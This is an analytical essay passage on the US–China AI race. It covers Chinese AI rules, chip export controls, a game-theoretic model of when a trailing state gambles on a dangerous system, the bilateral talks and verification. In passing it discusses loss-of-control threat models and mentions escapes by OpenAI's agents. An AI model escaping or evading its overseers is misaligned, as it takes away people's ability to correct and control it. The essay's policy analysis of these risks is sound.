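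In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration issued guidelines for AI agents that name "operational loss of control" as a security risk, Mint reports. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users must keep the final say over what agents do. Outside experts now assess some systems and test open models. Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) adds that a revised cybersecurity law now covers AI. But these rules, like the 2023 ones on generative AI, mainly cover products and do little to limit a laboratory's internal research.

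China's lower spending on AI is only weak evidence that it is not racing. Bank of America forecast that China would invest between $84 billion and $98 billion in AI in 2025, while the four largest American cloud companies spent around $400 billion, most of it on AI. A gap of that size would be strong evidence if Beijing could buy as many advanced chips as it liked, but export controls and limited domestic production explain much of the gap.

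Beijing has also rejected calls to slow down. In September, when a researcher's warning set off an American debate about AI safety, China's Foreign Ministry accused Washington of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Zhong wrote that the answer to the risk was certainly not to refuse to develop AI, and the Xinhua commentary said that safety was not meant to shackle it. If China's own warnings were only a trick to hold the Americans back, Beijing would have had good reason to welcome the debate.

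Beijing may have refused to slow AI development because a slowdown would preserve the American lead, or because it does not think the danger is close. Either way, the refusal does not show that it would gamble on deploying a dangerous system. By leaving one such system switched off, China would lose only what that system might have achieved, not the growth in factories, hospitals and offices that it would lose by slowing the whole industry.

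## How American conduct changes China's choice

The United States partly determines how much China would give up by leaving a dangerous AI system switched off. American companies and officials influence how far behind China is, how many chips it can use and how tolerable second place would be. They also influence how likely American AI is to cause a disaster.

### How large a lead is safe

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a wide American lead would make AI safer. He reasoned that a laboratory two months ahead of its rival could not stop to fix a problem without risking its lead, while one two years ahead could use part of that time for safety work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made much the same argument to ChinaTalk in early 2025 and suggested that a two-year lead would allow perhaps six months of safety work. In its *2028* paper, Anthropic proposed a lead of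 12 to 24 months and warned that in a closer race companies would release models without proper precautions and governments would hesitate to regulate them.

By September 2026 Amodei was more worried. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that companies had to slow down. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. But he also held that democracies could slow down only by the amount of their lead, as Bauschard notes in *The Race to What?* (2026). Most estimates put that lead at well under a year, so his plan needs a wider lead, Chinese cooperation, or for China to slow down when the United States does.

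ChinaTalk argues that China would slow down somewhat if the United States did. Chinese developers learn from American releases, so if American companies held each new model back for six more months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of material to learn from, and the gap between the two countries might hardly change. Parrack adds that the United States could match China's research speed with a fraction of its own chips and use the rest for safety and security. If they are right, the United States could already be much more cautious without falling behind.

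The United States would also have to want to be cautious. In September Donald Trump said the country was at least a year ahead, perhaps two, and was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He treated the lead as something to protect rather than as time to be more careful. A very short lead may rule out caution, but the United States would not necessarily be cautious even with a long one.

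The opposing argument is that a wide American lead could make China desperate. Bauschard writes that China could see the lead as "a closing window", and cites a 2025 report which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI before the advantage became durable. Those would be attacks, but the same fear could also lead Beijing to gamble on dangerous AI. It would do so only if it believed that the lead was permanent and that second place would be terrible, and if its own system were good enough to win.

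Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* doubts that any lead will be permanent, noting that the most popular model among users of Cursor, a coding tool, changed nearly every month in 2025. Anthropic's paper also says the competition has no finish line, but it talks of "locking in" a lead that would then reinforce itself. An official in Beijing who believed a lead could be locked in would conclude that China had little time left.

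The two sides are partly talking about American leads of different sizes. When the lead is narrow, China can hope to catch up, so it has good reason to wait, and the main danger is haste on both sides. When the lead is overwhelming, a Chinese gamble would almost certainly fail, and the United States has the most room for caution. The dangerous range is in between, where China is losing hope of catching up but its system might still win. Stafford and colleagues find that a trailing state gambles in roughly this range.

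A lead's length in months is a poor guide to whether it is narrow, middling or overwhelming. A 12-month lead might be middling if AI improves steadily but overwhelming during an intelligence explosion, so Anthropic's target could fall in either range. A lead that grows from narrow to overwhelming must also pass through the dangerous middle range.

Aschenbrenner anticipated part of this problem and proposed that once the United States was clearly going to win, it should offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, partly to avoid a last-ditch attack. But China would find American promises hardest to believe at that point.

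### Whether chip controls remove the means or add the motive

Until recently, Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing time to China. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, trained their flagship models this way.

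A rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to close this route. BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, says it wants to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a certain amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s, which is roughly 1% of Epoch AI's central estimate for Horinger.

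Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Officials will decide applications case by case, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains, so the rule could be strict or lenient in practice.

The rule is too new to show effects, but two Chinese executives have said that their biggest shortage is chips. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng as saying in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. It also quotes Wang Qi, a vice-president at Tencent's cloud business, as saying in 2025 that tighter controls would widen the AI adoption gap in the short term.

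Having fewer chips makes both gambling and patient catching-up less likely to work. By the earlier rule, d/(w − p) < e/(1 − e), the risk of disaster (d) that China should accept depends on how much the gamble's chance of winning (w) exceeds the chance of winning safely by waiting (p). If enmity (e) stays the same, chip controls reduce the temptation to gamble only if they lower w by more percentage points than they lower p. The table uses invented numbers to show how controls could help or backfire.

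| Situation | Chance that the gamble wins | Chance of winning safely by waiting | Enmity (e) | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 20% | 15% | 0.5 | 5% |
| Moderate controls | 15% | 3% | 0.5 | 12% |
| Moderate controls that also increase hostility | 15% | 3% | 0.6 | 18% |
| Severe controls that also increase hostility | 4% | 0% | 0.6 | 6% |

Controls are most likely to backfire while China still has a good chance of catching up, because they take away its reason to be patient. Once that chance has gone, tighter controls can only make gambling less attractive, unless they also make defeat look worse. The worst policy would convince Beijing that it could never catch up but leave it enough computing power for one serious gamble.

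This is harder to avoid because a new rule can change Beijing's expectations immediately but does not remove the chips already in China. Japan was in a similar position in 1941, when the American embargo left it with a shrinking stock of oil and a strong reason to use it. The comparison is imperfect, because a chip can run for years and Huawei makes more of them every year, whereas Japan could not replace the oil it burned. But a fixed stock of chips would still lose value as American computing capacity grew.

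Beijing has acted as though it can withstand the controls. In 2025 its regulators discouraged companies from buying some of the American chips that Washington allowed. Xi also met Trump on the day the new rule took effect, and they agreed to cooperate on AI safety. So far, the controls have probably limited what China could do with a dangerous system more than they have increased its desire to use one. That could change if American AI began to improve itself rapidly and Beijing blamed the controls for its own inability to respond.

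### American willingness to run risks

RedState's *Trump* (2026) reports that on 14 September Trump wrote that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI pleased only China and that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. If Xi had written this, Americans would probably quote it as proof that China was ready to gamble.

Other Republican leaders have put the race first. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, backed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Cruz argued that heavy regulation could make the United States lose the race with China, and Johnson cited national security. The Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1. Their support for the ban suggests that Cruz and Johnson considered losing to China a more urgent danger than unregulated AI, though it doesn't show that they would accept a risk of national ruin.

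Trump seems to think AI is decisive but controllable. 1news.az's *Trump calls for keeping an eye on AI* reports that in September he said it was a myth that AI could destroy humanity. In October he said that superintelligence could become "too super" and that people had to keep an eye on it. By then he had signed an agreement with technology companies on internal monitoring and independent audits. The October remark and the agreement are signs of some caution, but neither committed him to slowing down.

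Some people at American companies are more aware of the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, and that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Anthropic keeps building more powerful models, partly because it thinks less careful developers would otherwise take the lead. This is a clearer case of people knowingly risking catastrophe to stay ahead than anything on record from Beijing, although the decision is a company's rather than a government's.

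Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence count against it. Those reasons rest on the assumptions that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that governments understand this. If so, China would have good reason to attack an American project before it succeeded. An attack would be unlikely only if China did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project or thought it could win the race itself.

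The same assumptions make losing control more dangerous. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman think such an AI would be decisive only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when its makers would be most likely to lose control of it. Even if its makers kept control, the few people in charge of it could have enough power to end American democracy.

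Katzke and Futerman's argument is a good reply to anyone who wants to race because superintelligence would be all-powerful. It is less decisive for a government that expects its rival to build the system anyway, because staying out would not remove the danger. They also take no position on how likely loss of control is, so a government that put the risk at 2% could accept their whole argument about the stakes and still decide to race.

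American recklessness makes waiting worse for China, which may lose the race and then suffer an American disaster as well. In the earlier example, a 20% chance of such a disaster raised the risk that the trailing state should accept from 20% to 30%, provided that its victory would shut down the other project. Chinese officials can read Hubinger's estimate and have closely followed the escapes of OpenAI's agents, so their estimate of the American risk has probably risen this year. A more careful American programme would make waiting safer for China, even if it did not narrow the American lead.

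### What the talks have offered China

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May that their governments would begin talks on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the talks to produce a "protocol", particularly on keeping powerful models away from non-state groups. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the first session took place in September.

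When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold another round of talks by November. They did not say which incidents would justify using the channel or what information they would share, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, had urged both governments to discuss loss of control and ways to moderate the speed of development. Trump ruled out slowing down and said a country in the lead should not "open it up".

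The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026). They discussed superintelligence but did not agree on what it meant. The next day Trump promised "joint guardrails", and Bessent said the two sides had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little.

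These agreements could help in a crisis. If Beijing heard a false report that American AI had begun to improve itself uncontrollably, it could use a working channel to check with Washington. But an agreement about military decisions would not cover the use of AI to do AI research inside a data centre, which may be the most tempting gamble. The two governments have also announced no limit on how fast either may develop AI, and no American promise about what would happen to China if it lost. The talks have therefore done little to make coming second more acceptable to China.

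American rhetoric has sometimes made second place sound worse. Katzke and Futerman point out that in 2024 Amodei called for democracies to seek "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991". Xi regards the Soviet collapse of that year as a catastrophe, so the phrase would describe the outcome he most wants to avoid. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, he also called for continued chip controls. The state-run *Global Times* dismissed his essay as a "Cold War playbook", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Beijing will find it hard to believe that a proposal is about safety if it would also keep China behind.

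### Checking that the other side has stopped

Each side would also need to know that the other was keeping its word. Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic about this, because they think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. That may be true of a huge new government programme, but it is much less true of automated AI research, which a company can run on the same chips that serve its customers.

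Satellite images can help with only part of the problem. Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger had a very wide range, and images cannot show which programs the chips are running. Finding that out would require inspectors or monitoring equipment inside the building.

Amodei suggests a possible approach to inspection. Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check how it trains its models as well as the finished products. But these evaluators would come from friendly organisations. A Chinese inspector in an American laboratory might learn enough to help China catch up, and an American inspector in China might learn which buildings to attack. China would also have reason to hesitate because an inspection could reveal that it was further behind than Washington thought and weaken its position in the talks.

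Governments could start with something less intrusive, such as counting chips and limiting the number used in one training run. The November rule already calls for foreign data centres to identify their customers. Washington wrote it to exclude China, but both governments could use similar records to check a joint limit.

### When a trailing state would pause

A trailing state might drop out of the race even without a treaty. If it is going to lose whatever it does, it would rather lose to a rival that has not rushed. By dropping out visibly, it might persuade the leading state that it could slow down without losing its lead.

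Suppose American AI carries a 30% risk of disaster if China keeps chasing and a 10% risk if China stops. With enmity at 0.5, China's expected outcome is −0.65 if it chases with no chance of winning and −0.55 if it stops. It should stop unless chasing offers at least a 15% chance of winning safely. The table gives this threshold for other levels of enmity.

| Enmity (e) | China should stop if its chance of winning safely is below |
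|---|---|
| 0.2 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 15% |
| 0.9 | 2% |

If China could accept second place, it might therefore stop while it still had a fair chance of winning, but if it dreaded second place, it would stop only when its position was almost hopeless. In either case, it would need good evidence that the United States would slow down in response. If the United States widened its lead instead, China would have given up its chance for nothing. Trump's refusal to slow down while claiming a lead of at least a year weakens the case for stopping first. A short delay might also do little for safety if the technical problems take many years to solve.

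China also wants AI for its factories, hospitals and offices, even if that AI is second-best. So it would be far more likely to accept a pause that applied only to AI systems that help build their successors. Even that would hurt its companies. For example, according to jacquesthibs, the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

A joint freeze would keep China some months behind the United States, which is worse for China than catching up but much better than falling further behind. This supports the blog Noahpinion's claim that China is more likely to cooperate on safety if the United States is comfortably ahead. The prospect of falling further behind could also push China towards a gamble if Washington offered it no deal. Beijing still seems to expect to catch up, so it may become interested in a freeze only when American AI starts to pull away, which is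 when Washington would have the least reason to agree.
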